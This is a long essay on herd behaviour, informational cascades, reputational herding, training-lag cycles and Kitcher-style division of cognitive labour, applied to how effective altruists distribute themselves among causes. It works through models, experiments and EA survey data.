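Careful people with good motives can herd. Banerjee (1992), in *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior*, imagines 100 people choosing in turn between two restaurants. Before anyone gets a hint, restaurant A has a 51% chance of being better. Each person then gets a private hint, and all the hints are equally reliable. Ninety-nine hints favour B, but the person whose hint favours A chooses first and goes to A. The second person's hint cancels out the first person's, so the second relies on the 51% and also goes to A. The third person learns nothing from the second's choice, because the second would have chosen A with either hint, so the third is in the same position and goes to A too. All 100 people end up at A, although their hints together make it practically certain that B is better. If the second person had followed their own hint, the third would have gone to B, and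 so would everyone else.

Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992), in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*, call this an informational cascade, a run of choices in which each person rationally ignores private evidence because earlier choices outweigh it. Their simplest model also applies to causes. Suppose that newcomers choose one at a time between causes A and B, and that A is better, though they initially think each is equally likely to be the better one. Each newcomer privately gathers evidence that points to the right cause 70% of the time, and sees earlier newcomers' choices but not their evidence. Anyone whose evidence is evenly balanced tosses a coin.

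1. Ann goes first and follows her own evidence.
2. Bob can work out Ann's evidence from her choice. If his evidence agrees with hers, he makes the same choice. If it doesn't, the two cancel out and he tosses a coin.
3. Suppose Ann and Bob both chose A. Carol knows that Ann's evidence favoured A and that Bob's probably did. Their choices alone make it 75% likely that A is better. If Carol's own evidence favours B, the figure falls to 57%, which is still above half, so she enters A whatever her evidence.
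4. Dan realises that Carol's choice tells him nothing. He is in the same position as she was, so he enters A, and so does everyone after him.
5. If Ann and Bob chose differently, their choices cancel out, and Carol starts again in Ann's position.

After Ann and Bob have chosen, there is a 59.5% chance that both are in A, a 19.5% chance that both are in B, and a 21% chance that they have split. Since a split restarts the process, the chance that the group eventually settles on B is 19.5 ÷ (19.5 + 59.5), or 24.7%. A cascade has almost always begun by the tenth person, and once it has, later arrivals don't change which cause the group settles on.

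If the newcomers had instead chosen independently and then taken a majority vote, they would have done much better:

| Number of people | Chance that the last person to choose in sequence is wrong | Chance that a majority of independent voters is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% |
| 3 | 25.8% | 21.6% |
| 11 | 24.7% | 7.8% |
| 21 | 24.7% | 2.6% |
| 101 | 24.7% | below 0.01% |

The 24.7% figure assumes that people whose evidence is balanced toss a coin. If they followed their own private evidence instead, each early choice would be more informative and the group would be wrong 15.5% of the time, which is still far worse than a vote among a few dozen people.

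A slightly better-informed leader makes things worse. If Ann's evidence were right 71% of the time and everyone else's 70%, Bob and all the others would follow her even when their own evidence disagreed. The group would then be right 71% of the time, compared with 75% if everyone were equally informed. Something similar could happen if newcomers treated one organisation's ranking of causes as a little more reliable than their own judgement and simply adopted it.

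Cascades are also fragile, because so little evidence supports them. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch calculate how much occasional public evidence helps, even when it is no better than one person's private evidence. If each person's evidence is right 75% of the time, a sequence of 1,000 people ends in the correct cascade with probability 81%. An average of one public release per 1,000 people raises this to 86%, and ten raise it to 98%. They suggest that cascades may explain some sudden reversals, such as one among 84 growers in a New Mexico village. The share using a new hybrid corn rose from nothing in 1945 to 60% in 1947, then fell to 3% in 1949, when the villagers decided that it tasted worse. Taste is a good reason to drop a crop, so this may have been ordinary learning.

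Conformity leads to overshoot because people see others' choices but not the evidence behind them. In *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (2021), by Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, people who can see all their predecessors' evidence eventually settle on the right option. Effective altruists publish long arguments for their views, which should help prevent overshoot, but only if newcomers weigh those arguments. Many may notice only which causes the people they respect have chosen.

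### A herd can pick the better cause and still overshoot

In the cascade model, an option is equally good however many people choose it, whereas causes have diminishing returns. Suppose 50 people work on each cause and 100 newcomers are about to join. The value of the work is 60 ln(a) + 40 ln(b), as in the example of the twenty newcomers, but this time the newcomers don't know which cause is more valuable.

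| How the newcomers choose | Newcomers in A and B | Good added |
|---|---|---|
| Best split | 70 and 30 | 71.3 |
| Each follows their own evidence | About 70 and 30 | 71.2 on average |
| Cascade on A, the better cause | 100 and 0 | 65.9 |
| Cascade on B | 0 and 100 | 43.9 |

Even after a cascade on A, the better cause, the next person would add 0.4 units there and 0.8 in B. Since a quarter of cascades settle on B, herding adds about 60.5 units on average, 15% less than the best split. People who follow their own evidence divide almost perfectly in this example, but that is a coincidence. With other numbers, their disagreement would still do some good because it keeps people in both causes.

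These newcomers ask only which cause is more important. If they also noticed how crowded A had become, some of them would go to B and the herd would stop growing. They are less likely to notice crowding when its effects take years to appear.

### Reputation

People may also herd to protect their careers. Scharfstein and Stein (1990), in *Herd Behavior and Investment*, describe managers who copy other managers' investments and ignore their own knowledge. This wastes information but can be rational for managers who worry about how the labour market judges them.

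In their model, some managers are able and others are not, and nobody can tell which is which. Able managers tend to get the same informative signal, while the others get only noise. Suppose half of all managers are able, all the able ones get the same signal, and the others in effect toss a coin. If two managers choose honestly and agree, an employer who doesn't yet know how the investments will turn out should raise their estimate of the chance that the second is able from 50% to 60%. If they disagree, it should fall to 33%. So the second manager has a reason to agree whatever the evidence. Managers who made the same choice are also safer if the investment fails, which *Reputational Herding*, a set of lecture slides by Moreno de Barreda (2011), sums up as "share the blame".

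Ottaviani and Sørensen (2000), in a comment on *Herd Behavior and Investment*, show that its model produces herding in all but degenerate cases, even without the assumption that able managers see the same thing. Reputational herding may therefore be more common than the original argument implied.

Effective altruism has the conditions for reputational herding, since a few funders and employers assess many applicants. A grantmaker who backs a cause that disappoints will look worse if few others made the same mistake. Better evidence about an obscure cause can break an informational cascade, but it may not change the choices of people who copy others to protect their reputations, since they may already be ignoring good evidence.

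### One opinion counted several times

Deferring to well-informed people is sensible, but their agreement is weaker evidence when several of them have relied on the same source. Suppose Nadia asks five friends which cause is better, and all five say A. She thinks each is right 70% of the time. If they reached their views independently, the odds in favour of A are (7 ÷ 3)⁵, or about 69 to 1. If all five accepted the same article, which is itself right 70% of the time, the odds are only 7 to 3.

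Suppose Nadia has worked in the field and has evidence for B that is right 90% of the time. If she counts the article once, she should put the chance that A is better at about 21% and enter B. If she counts it five times, she will put the chance at 88% and enter A. The next person will then count her choice as a sixth opinion.

In a cascade, people know how little they can learn from each choice. Carol knows that Bob may have tossed a coin, and Dan knows that Carol was only following. People who double-count become more confident with every follower, so a little contrary evidence won't change their minds as it would in a true cascade. March and Ziegelmeyer (2018), in *Excessive Herding in the Laboratory*, report that an earlier experiment by Eyster, Rabin and Weizsäcker found strong evidence of this mistake. Participants saw what earlier groups had chosen and imitated them too much because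 they failed to allow for the overlap in those groups' information.

### Training for a shortage that has closed

A cause can overshoot even when nobody copies anybody, if people take years to train. The National Academy of Engineering's *Understanding the Educational and Career Pathways of Engineers* (2018) explains this with the cobweb model. When demand for engineers jumps, as it did after the United States founded NASA in 1958, no new engineers are available, so wages rise and employers complain of a shortage. The high wages attract students, who all graduate about four years later. Wages then fall, people talk of a glut, and enrolment drops until there is a shortage again.

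Suppose a cause has 50 vacant posts, and 20 students start a four-year course every year that they still see vacancies. The vacancies stay at 50 until the first students graduate in year four, and by then four classes have enrolled. Students see 30 vacancies in year four and 10 in year five, so two more classes enrol. In total, 120 people train for 50 posts. If training took one year, the same rule would produce 60 graduates, a surplus of 10 instead of 70.

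Freeman (1976) developed the idea in *A cobweb model of the supply and starting salary of new engineers*, using the American market between 1948 and 1972. A Virginia Tech thesis, *Engineering undergraduate enrollment and the engineering labor market* (1988), repeated his analysis and extended it to 1986. Its model fitted enrolment closely, and research spending and the relative pay of new engineers were among the main influences on enrolment. This is good evidence that students respond to pay, but weaker evidence that they fail to look ahead, since a far-sighted student would also welcome higher pay that was likely to last.

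The National Academy of Engineering expects the cycle to settle faster when students look further ahead or when employers can find people without long training. Since the United States expanded temporary visas for skilled workers in 1990, for example, employers have been able to recruit abroad within about a year. For effective altruists, the risk is greatest in jobs that require a doctorate and smaller in jobs that people can enter after a short fellowship. 80,000 Hours' *Why are wages less stable in skilled professions?* explains the same cycle. Someone deciding what to study can avoid the trap by counting the people already in training as well as the vacancies, but anyone told that a field is "short of people" has usually heard only about the vacancies.

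### Herding in the laboratory

Economists have tested the cascade model many times, including in experiments by Anderson and Holt in the 1990s. Typically, the experimenter secretly picks one of two states at random and gives each participant a private clue of known reliability. Participants guess the state in turn, seeing earlier guesses but not the clues behind them, and earn money for a correct guess.

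Cascades do form, but people are often reluctant to join them. Weizsäcker (2010), in *Do We Follow Others when We Should?*, pooled 13 experiments and found that when participants would have earned more by following the others than by trusting their own clue, they trusted their clue in most cases. In an earlier version of the paper (2008), he estimated that they earned only 53% of what they could have in these situations, hardly more than by guessing at random. The average participant went against their own clue only when the odds that it was wrong were above 2 to 1, although anything above even odds should have been enough.

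Ziegelmeyer, March and Krügel (2012), in their comment on *Do We Follow Others when We Should?*, found a milder version of the problem. Weizsäcker had in effect estimated the reliability of the clues from the results, whereas they used the true reliability, which the participants knew. Their data, about 95% of which was also in his, covered 30,683 decisions by 2,948 people. When following others paid better, participants did so 60% of the time, compared with 44% in his estimate. They earned 87% of the possible amount in these situations and 93% when it was best to trust their own clue. So participants learned from others moderately well, and mostly erred by following too little.

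This stubbornness helps the group, because people who act on their own evidence reveal it to those who come later. But participants in these experiments all had clues of fairly similar quality. March and Ziegelmeyer tested what happens when some people know much more than others. Seven participants with clues that were right 67% of the time made public guesses in turn. Eight others watched and made private guesses, using clues that were right 57%, 67% or 86% of the time.

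A run of identical public guesses, however long, never held more information than about two of the 67% clues, so participants with an 86% clue should always have trusted their clue. Yet once the guesses against it outnumbered those for it by four or more, the average participant followed the majority. This left them worse off than if they had never seen the public guesses. Participants with 57% clues made the opposite mistake and gave their weak evidence too much weight.

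In a follow-up experiment, participants could see other people's clues instead of their guesses. Those with strong clues still followed the crowd too often, so the problem is partly how people add up evidence, not only how they interpret other people's choices. The specialists with the best reasons to disagree may therefore be the most likely to defer too much to a long line of colleagues. This is an inference from small bets about abstract states, and people have far more time to think when choosing a career.

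### Why effective altruists change cause

Effective altruists change their minds about causes, often in the same direction. In Rethink Charity's *EA Survey 2019 Series*, 42% of the 1,944 people who answered the question said they now prioritised a different cause from when they joined. Of those who named their old cause, 57% had moved away from global poverty. When asked to pick one broad cause, 53% of those who had changed chose the long-term future, which includes AI and other catastrophic risks. The overall figure was 41%, which implies about 32% among those who hadn't changed. More engaged members were 1.9 times as likely to have changed cause.

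The gap between more and less engaged members persisted in the 2024 survey. Highly engaged respondents wanted to give 38.9% of the movement's resources to longtermist causes and 29.6% to causes that help people alive today. Less engaged respondents wanted to give 29.7% and 45.8%, respectively. At least three things could produce this pattern.

The most flattering explanation is that people changed causes because they became better informed. People often hear of effective altruism through global health and meet the arguments for other causes later, so those who engage more will have had more reasons to change. The 57% figure is also less striking than it looks, because if 57% of all members began with global poverty, they left it at the same rate as people left other causes.

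Conformity could produce the same movement, because people who engage more also spend more time with others who have already changed. The 2019 survey offers some support. After allowing for other differences, members of LessWrong, an online forum about rationality where AI is a major topic, were about 20 percentage points more likely than non-members to choose the long-term future. People who had received coaching from 80,000 Hours were 15 points more likely to do so than those who hadn't. People who came to the movement through The Life You Can Save, which focuses on poverty, were 16 points more likely to choose global poverty. If everyone were converging on the same evidence, how they joined should matter less. But people who already worry about AI are more likely to join LessWrong. These models also explained no more than about 15% of the variation, so groups are far from determining what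 their members think.

Selective staying means that people who disagree with the majority leave or become less involved, without anyone needing to change their mind. A small difference in how often each group becomes highly engaged could account for the whole gap in 2024. Suppose 34 of 100 members favour longtermist causes and 66 favour others. If 53% of the first group and 43% of the second become highly engaged, longtermists will make up 39% of the highly engaged and 30% of the rest. Selective staying can't explain why 42% of respondents in 2019 reported changing their minds. But it may make the changes look more one-sided than they were, since people who changed in the other direction may have left before the survey.

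These figures are hard to reconcile with a full cascade, which would put nearly everyone on the same side. Highly engaged members in 2024 still wanted to divide resources among several causes. Milder conformity remains possible, and it may be stronger in people's choice of jobs than in their answers to an anonymous questionnaire. The surveys can't separate conformity from the other two explanations because they don't follow the same people from year to year.

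### A test for herding

Agreement isn't evidence of herding, since people who reason well from the same facts should often agree. Signs of a cascade are that the outcome seems arbitrary and is fragile, and that some people ignored their own evidence. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch look for cases in which people decide in turn, combine their own evidence with what others did, learn more from actions than from conversation, and face no outside pressure to conform. Effective altruists meet the first two conditions. They don't clearly meet the other two, because they argue at length and because funding and jobs reward people for entering certain causes.

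Someone who wants to know how far to trust a majority can work out how many independent judgements it contains:

1. Ask each person what convinced them, and count everyone who relied on the same source as one.
2. Leave out anyone who knew the majority's view before forming their own, unless they can point to evidence that the others lacked.
3. Do the same for the minority, and compare the two numbers.

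Suppose thirty colleagues favour A and three favour B. Twenty-seven of the thirty rely on one report, and the other six people each studied the question alone. Counting the report once, there are four independent judgements for A and three for B. If each is right 70% of the time, there is a 70% chance that A is better, and one more piece of equally good evidence for B would make it a toss-up. If all thirty had worked independently, that evidence would hardly matter. The test can't show that the majority is wrong, and it depends on people remembering honestly how they formed their views.

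To test the whole community, its organisations could ask newcomers to rank the causes and give their reasons before they attend their first event, and then ask the same people again each year, including those who leave. The three explanations predict different results:

| Explanation | People who stay | People who leave |
|---|---|---|
| Better information | Change in the same direction whichever group they joined, and can name the evidence that changed their mind | Have similar rankings to those who stay |
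| Conformity | Move towards the average view of the group they joined, often without new reasons | May have moved less towards that view |
| Selective staying | Keep roughly the same rankings | Disagreed with the majority more from the start |

Organisers could also ask a random half of the respondents to sign their answers and let the rest stay anonymous. If the anonymous answers were more varied, reputation would be part of the explanation, because people who sincerely agree with the majority have no reason to answer differently in private.

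## Why some people should work on what looks second best

People can also crowd into one cause without copying each other. If they all have the same evidence and weigh it correctly, they will agree about which cause is best. If each of them then works on that cause, nobody will work on the others.

In *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, Kitcher (1990) imagines that on the morning of 23 April 1787 the evidence gave the phlogiston theory, the old account of burning, a 51% chance of being right and Antoine Lavoisier's new chemistry a 49% chance. At noon an experiment by Lavoisier reversed the two figures. If every chemist had worked on the better-supported theory, they would all have worked on phlogiston until noon and switched to the new chemistry as soon as they heard the news. Someone assigning chemists to theories would have wanted some on each, both before and after noon.

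Kitcher thinks science benefits when some people stay with a losing theory. In the 1920s and 1930s geophysicists seemed to have proved that no force could move the continents, but a few geologists, notably Alexander du Toit, went on developing the theory of continental drift, which turned out to be right. Joseph Priestley was wrong about phlogiston and held on to it longer than was reasonable. Even so, Kitcher says, it was not a bad thing for chemistry that somebody gave the theory every chance.

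### Two ways to find a molecule

Kitcher works out the mathematics for a group of chemists who want to know the structure of a molecule. They can take X-ray photographs or build models by guesswork, and everyone agrees that X-rays are more promising. In his simplest version, the chance that a method succeeds when n people use it is:

Chance of success = p × (1 − e^(−kn))

Here p is the chance of success with unlimited workers, and k measures how quickly extra workers help. To simplify the algebra, he assumes that the two methods can't both succeed, so their chances of success can be added.

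Suppose there are 100 chemists, and p is 50% for X-rays and 30% for models. Let k be 0.05, so that 14 people give a method half its full chance of success.

| How the chemists choose | On X-rays | On models | Chance that somebody finds the structure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone uses the better method | 100 | 0 | 50% |
| Best split | 55 | 45 | 74% |
| Each tries to win a prize for the discovery | 66 | 34 | 73% |

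When everyone uses X-rays, the hundredth person adds about 0.02 percentage points to the chance of success, while the first person to build models would add 1.5. Kitcher shows that the best number of people on the better method is (kN + ln p₁ − ln p₂) ÷ 2k, where N is the size of the group. By this formula, a group of ten chemists or fewer does best if all of them use X-rays. The case for dividing is stronger when the group is larger and when the two methods are closer in promise.

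The split does better on average because each method has diminishing returns, so the argument for it doesn't depend on a dislike of risk. The same argument applies to causes to the extent that their returns also diminish.

The chemists all choose X-rays because each wants to use the method that works. A chemist who only wanted the structure found, by whatever method, would notice that the model builders needed help more. Kitcher calls this way of choosing an "altruistic ideal of rationality" and thinks it differs from what philosophers have traditionally meant by rationality. Effective altruists have already adopted something like it, so their main difficulty is estimating the curves.

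Dividing the group isn't always better. For two rival theories, Kitcher compares putting everyone on the leading theory with giving each theory enough people for a fair trial. Let q₁ and q₂ be the chances that each theory is true, and p the chance that a true theory overcomes its current problems when enough people work on it. If everyone works on one theory, the result is worth u₁ if it is true and −u₁ if it is false. If the group divides and settles the question, the result is worth a smaller amount, u₂. Dividing is then better when:

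p × u₂ > (q₁ − q₂) × u₁

Suppose u₁ is 10, u₂ is 6 and p is 50%, so the left side is 3. If the theories are 51% and 49% likely to be true, the right side is only 0.2, and dividing people between them is far better. The two sides are equal when the leading theory is 65% likely to be true. Above that, everyone should work on it.

### Dividing labour with prizes

The chemists in the last row of the table care only about winning the prize. If a method works, everyone using it has an equal chance of winning. Each chemist divides a method's chance of success by the number of people using it, and moves to whichever method gives better odds. The selfish group does nearly as well as it would with the best split. Kitcher shows that if k is large, prize-seekers split between the two methods in roughly the ratio of the methods' prospects, which here is 5 to 3.

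Slightly too many of the researchers use X-rays because they look at their average share, as people who compare Shapley values do, and not at what they add.

Prizes work less well when a method needs a critical mass. Kitcher also considers an S-shaped curve, on which the first few people achieve very little. Suppose 30 people are enough to give either method its full chance of success. If all 100 chemists use X-rays, each has a 0.5% chance of the prize. A chemist who switches to models alone has a 0.1% chance, so nobody switches. But if seven switch together, each of them has a 0.59% chance, and other chemists gain by following them. The group ends up with 63 on X-rays and 37 on models, which gives both methods their full chance. Kitcher suggests that laboratory directors can help, because when they change methods their staff come with them. A founder who recruits a whole team for a neglected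 project can help effective altruists in the same way.

Scientists compete under the priority rule, which gives the credit for a discovery to whoever makes it first and little or none to anyone close behind. In *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science* (2003), Michael Strevens explains the rule as a way to spread scientists among research programmes so that society benefits most. Society gains little from a second discovery of the same thing, so a rule that doesn't reward it discourages people from joining a programme that others will probably beat. The less promising programme still attracts some people, because they would share the credit with fewer others if it succeeded first.

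The rule also has drawbacks. In *Novelty versus Replicability* (2017), Felipe Romero argues that Strevens's defence assumes too much about how reliable findings are, and that the rule discourages scientists from repeating each other's experiments. In *Priority and privilege in scientific discovery* (2020), Rubin and Schneider doubt that it rewards people fairly, given how news of discoveries spreads among scientists. Effective altruists would face both problems if they relied on credit to spread people among causes. Few would want to check earlier results, and the credit might be shared unfairly.

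### Talking less

Kevin Zollman found another way to keep a minority at work, which is to limit what people hear about each other's results. Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor (2017), in *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?*, explain his simulations using doctors who can prescribe an old drug that works 50% of the time or a new one. The doctors know that the new drug works either 50.1% or 49.9% of the time, but not which. In fact it is slightly better. Each doctor starts with a random degree of confidence in it, and then every round has three steps:

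1. Each doctor gives 1,000 patients whichever drug they currently think is better.
2. They see their own results and those of the colleagues they are linked to.
3. They update their confidence using Bayes's rule, the standard formula for revising a probability when new evidence arrives.

Prescribing the old drug produces no evidence about the new one. If the new drug is better but every doctor gives up on it, they will never discover their mistake.

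Zollman (2007) simulated groups of three to ten doctors choosing between two drugs. Groups in which everyone saw everyone's results agreed sooner, but more often on the worse drug, than groups arranged in a ring, where each doctor saw only two neighbours' results. The drugs differed so little that the better one cured fewer than 500 patients in about 46% of batches of a thousand. If everyone sees the same unlucky batches, everyone may give up on the better drug at once. In a ring, some doctors don't see those batches and keep testing it.

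A second version, from 2010, produced the same benefit by giving the doctors extreme starting beliefs that were hard to shift. But when Zollman combined extreme beliefs with few links, some doctors never changed their minds and the group never agreed. He concluded that a community needs "transient diversity", meaning disagreement that lasts long enough to test the options and then ends. *Maintaining Transient Diversity Is a General Principle for Improving Collective Problem Solving* argues that many other things that help teams find good solutions, such as people's reluctance to change their habits, work the same way.

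Zollman believed that groups with fewer links would do better whatever numbers he used. Rosenstock and her colleagues tested a much wider range of settings, running at least 10,000 simulations of each, and found that the advantage was usually too small to detect. With ten doctors and 1,000 patients each, it was below two percentage points when the new drug worked 51% of the time. It had disappeared when the drug worked 52.5% of the time, a rate at which only about one batch in twenty would be misleading. With 100 doctors and Zollman's original drugs, the ring was right 100% of the time and the fully linked group 99.12%, but the ring took an average of 1,977 rounds and the fully linked group took 20.

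When good data are scarce, it seems odd to stop people from seeing them. They suggest instead that a few stubborn or curious researchers keep testing the less promising option, so that everyone can share results without the group giving up on it too early. A related model by Erich Kummerfeld and Zollman supports this. When researchers tried the apparently worse option 5% of the time, they did better linked in a ring than with everyone linked to everyone else. When they tried it 35% of the time, the reverse was true.

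Zollman's historical example has also weakened. Bacteria cause most peptic ulcers, but doctors neglected this idea for decades. Zollman blamed a 1954 study in which the gastroenterologist Eddy Palmer examined 1,180 people and found no bacteria, using a method unsuitable for detecting them. In *Rethinking the history of peptic ulcer disease*, Radomski, Šešelja and Naumann (2021) analysed English-language research from the decade before Palmer's study and concluded that doctors had already abandoned the bacterial theory. They add that other historical cases of too much communication may be hard to find.

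Zollman's result probably applies better to research approaches within a cause than to the choice between causes. In his model, the minority who work on the option that looks worse are useful because they keep producing data about it. But someone who spends ten years trying to prevent a rare catastrophe may learn a lot about methods and almost nothing about whether the catastrophe was likely.

### Mavericks

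Michael Weisberg and Ryan Muldoon (2009) instead modelled people who don't yet know what the options are. Weisberg's research summary, *Division of Cognitive Labor*, describes the model as a landscape in which each point is an approach to research and its height is how much that approach would achieve. Scientists learn the shape of the landscape only by exploring it. In the 2009 simulations, the landscape was mostly flat with two hills, and each scientist used one of three strategies. Some ignored everyone else's discoveries. Followers preferred approaches that others had already tried and found promising. Mavericks avoided approaches that anyone had tried.

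In Weisberg and Muldoon's simulations, groups of followers did worse than people working alone, and groups of mavericks did far better than both. Adding mavericks to a group of followers made the followers more productive, because the mavericks found better approaches for them to copy. Weisberg and Muldoon thought a mixture of the two would be best in many fields.

J. McKenzie Alexander, Johannes Himmelreich and Christopher Thompson (2015) argued that seeking out novel approaches need not be the best way to search, and that errors in the original work had led to its conclusions about dividing labour. They also extended the model to more complicated landscapes and found reasons to doubt that learning from other people helps much there. The case for mavericks therefore depends heavily on how the options are arranged, which explorers don't know.

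A later simulation, *Better than Best*, finds a benefit from much milder nonconformity, in which nobody has to avoid other people's work. Groups whose members moved to a randomly chosen solution better than their own sometimes outperformed groups whose members always moved to the best one available, because the first groups took longer to converge on one solution.

### Argmax and softmax

Effective altruists have their own version of Kitcher's problem. In *We can do better than argmax*, Gavin Leech and Jan Kulveit criticise the habit of estimating how good each cause is and then putting everything into the one with the highest score, which mathematicians call the argmax. They accept that this works for one extra donation or researcher, and they think it serves global health fairly well. But when a whole community does this, they say, too many people enter one cause, nobody looks for causes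 missing from the list, and people switch whenever two close estimates change places. They have seen people lose years to such switches.

Their alternative borrows from a function called softmax, which turns scores into shares. If cause i has a score of vᵢ, its share is:

Share of cause i = e^(vᵢ ÷ T) ÷ the sum of e^(vⱼ ÷ T) over all the causes

T is the "temperature". At a high temperature the shares are nearly equal, and at a low one almost everything goes to the top cause. For three causes with scores of 10, 8 and 5:

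| Temperature | Cause scoring 10 | Cause scoring 8 | Cause scoring 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 98% | 2% | under 0.1% |
| 2 | 69% | 25% | 6% |
| 10 | 41% | 34% | 25% |

Leech and Kulveit propose that a community start at a high "temperature", with its people spread widely across causes, and lower the temperature as it learns from what happens in each. Some people would then work on the second- and third-ranked causes even if everyone agreed on the ranking.

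Suppose two causes score 10 and 9.9, and new evidence reverses the scores. If everyone works on the top-scoring cause (argmax), everyone moves. If people are divided by softmax with a temperature of 2, the first cause's share falls from 51% to 49%.

The formula leaves out diminishing returns, though, which limits its use. Suppose that each doubling of the people in a cause does good in proportion to the cause's score. The best split is then 43%, 35% and 22%, which the highest temperature in the table nearly matches. At a temperature of 2, the next person would do about six times as much good in the lowest-scoring cause as in the highest. Anyone who knows enough about how returns diminish to choose the right temperature could work out the split directly. That split remains best even if everyone is certain of the scores, so a community with diminishing returns shouldn't lower the temperature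 to zero.

Leech and Kulveit concede that a perfectly coordinated community could get the right answer from argmax by including each person's skills, the room in each cause and the value of learning more. But they argue that people can't do this calculation themselves, so many adjust 80,000 Hours' ranking slightly for personal fit. Softmax is most useful as a reminder that a ranking isn't enough to decide where each person should work.

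Accepting that some people should work on a second-best cause also lets them be honest about which cause they think is best. Leech and Kulveit complain that effective altruists who work on something other than the top cause feel they have to show that their own cause is the top one, and may even persuade themselves that AI will arrive later than they used to think. Kitcher considered the same separation between believing a theory and working on it. He thought it made sense only for members of a community, because someone seeking the truth alone would have no reason to develop a theory they thought was probably false.

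### A guess at the ideal spread

Benjamin Todd has put numbers on the portfolio that effective altruists should aim for. His estimate for 80,000 Hours supposes that everyone agrees on the priorities and that each area can absorb about the same amount of extra resources:

| Type of work | Share of the community |
|---|---|
| The most effective area | 40% |
| The next one or two areas | 23% |
| Research into which problems matter most | 12% |
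| Neglected areas that might become top priorities | 15% |
| Areas with a high chance of success | 10% |

The figures come from weighing several considerations, not from a model. These considerations include diminishing returns, the value of information, and the way clear successes in areas such as global health help the movement's reputation. Todd would widen the spread if members disagreed about the priorities, which they do.

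Todd also suggests that the community should put 5% to 30% of its resources into gaining information, through research or by testing new approaches. Priorities research and neglected areas together make up 27% of his portfolio, which is near the top of that range. With 3,000 dedicated members, the range would mean 150 to 900 people exploring full-time. He guesses the real number is lower, because most people choose one of a few leading areas or a cause that is already popular elsewhere, such as climate change. But he doubts enough people would be good at exploring.

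Todd's portfolio doesn't imply that the next person should avoid the top area. If 300 of 1,000 members work there and the ideal is 400, the area is 100 people short, even if it is by far the most crowded. Todd says the top areas will be the most effective places to work until the community reaches its ideal spread, and he thinks it probably hasn't yet.

### When contrarian entry makes sense

Contrarian entry means choosing a cause or approach partly because most of the community is going elsewhere. It is a mistake when people treat crowding as a sufficient reason. Suppose 300 people work on a popular cause and 50 on a neglected one, and doubling the number of people does ten times as much good in the popular cause as in the neglected one. If returns are logarithmic, the next person would still do two-thirds more good in the popular cause, which would keep an advantage until it had 500 people.

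Readers of Leech and Kulveit's essay disagreed in this way about AI. One thought too few effective altruists went into AI safety, partly because they underestimated the risk or found the work intimidating, and worried that people would take the essay as a reason to leave. Another thought too few people in the world worked on it but too large a share of effective altruists did. Leech and Kulveit both spend most of their time on AI. All of them could accept everything Kitcher says and still disagree, because they have different estimates of the curves and of who is best suited to the work.

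A contrarian choice is easiest to justify when the person making it can learn something that others will use. Suppose a researcher could do 1 unit of good a year in the popular cause and 0.5 in a neglected one. Spending a year in the neglected cause gives her a 1% chance of discovering that people could do 2 more units a year there than in the popular one. If only she would act on the discovery, for the remaining 20 years of her career, that chance is worth 0.4 units on average. Her year of exploring is then worth 0.9 units, slightly less than staying in the popular cause. If ten others would also move for 20 years, her year is worth 4.9 units. So exploring is worthwhile mainly in a community that responds to what explorers find, and only if the explorer publishes failures as well as successes.

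People also have good reason to go elsewhere if their skills suit the neglected cause unusually well, or if they expect the popular one to attract too many people before they finish training. Someone with strong private evidence should also act on it, because doing so prevents cascades. But automatically doing the opposite of the majority gives the next person no more information than automatically following it.

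Disagreement can also last too long. *How should we promote transient diversity in science?* (2023) warns that methods of keeping people exploring can do harm by delaying agreement on a theory that works, and suggests that funding bodies could coordinate research topics instead. A funder can pay for work on a minority approach and stop once the results are in, without relying on anyone's stubbornness. In effective altruism, though, this would again depend on the judgement of one dominant funder.

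Contrarians can herd too. Everyone who wants to be different and reads the movement's best-known list of neglected causes will see the same cause at the top. They are then like the twenty newcomers who each expected the others to enter cause A and so all entered B. If 400 people read the list and a quarter of them move to the top cause, 100 people will arrive for 20 places.

Like those newcomers, they could choose at random, each with a 5% chance of moving. A public register of who is considering the cause would work better, because the people best suited to it could move. It would help if those who registered also said where they ranked the cause, so that nobody mistook twenty people filling a gap for twenty people who thought it the most important problem in the world.

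## Episodes of boom and bust

Effective altruists have never kept such a register, and many of them have several times moved in the same direction within a few years. It is harder to say whether they went too far. Returns in a cause usually fall from the first dollar, so falling returns show overshoot only if they have dropped below what the same money or work would achieve elsewhere. Few people are in a position to compare the two. In a comment on MacAskill's *Should you switch away from earning to give?* (2016), an employee of Open Philanthropy pointed out that donors mostly see projects that found money, although the projects that didn't are better evidence of what the next dollar could do. The employee suggested listing people who had tried and failed to raise money in the past year or two, along with what they did instead.

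Unsuccessful applicants are easier to count. A large number of them suggests that the next applicant will add little, but it may also mean that employers can't expand. 80,000 Hours explains in *Think twice before talking about talent gaps* that an organisation can have enough money and skilled applicants and still be unable to grow, for example because its managers can't supervise more staff. Several organisations told 80,000 Hours in 2018 that they lacked neither money nor skills.

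Advisers lose some credibility when they tell people to stop following their earlier advice, so such a reversal is worth taking seriously. But advice can be right one year and wrong three years later because circumstances have changed. A reversal is evidence of overshoot only if the old advice was drawing in too many people at the time.

### Earning to give

Earning to give means taking a well-paid job to donate much of the salary. 80,000 Hours promoted the idea heavily when it launched. In July 2015 MacAskill, one of its founders, wrote a post (80,000 Hours, 2015) to correct the impression that the organisation recommended little else. He said that earning to give was simpler and more memorable than the rest of its advice, and that journalists loved it because it was controversial. He regretted not steering them away from it.

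According to *The 2014 Survey of Effective Altruists*, 34.1% of members who indicated a career were by then aiming to earn to give. To show how far 80,000 Hours' own view had moved, MacAskill and three colleagues each estimated the share of altruistic graduates from good universities who, if they were open to any career, should aim to earn to give in the long term. Their answers were 10%, 15%, 15% and 20%.

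The figures describe different groups, so the apparent overshoot by a factor of two may not be real. The four estimates covered only the next graduates to choose a career who were open to any path. MacAskill thought that many other people would enjoy a lucrative career and dislike working for a charity, so they could reasonably earn to give. That was one of his reasons for sending the flexible graduates elsewhere. A share above 15% among all members could therefore have been right.

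The survey's figure is also unreliable. The organisers, from the small groups .impact and Charity Science, tried to reach as many members as they could and analysed responses from 813 people who said they belonged to the movement. LessWrong advertised the survey on its main page, while Giving What We Can didn't email its members about it. One critic said he wouldn't be surprised if LessWrong readers were over-represented by 5–10%, or by a factor of three.

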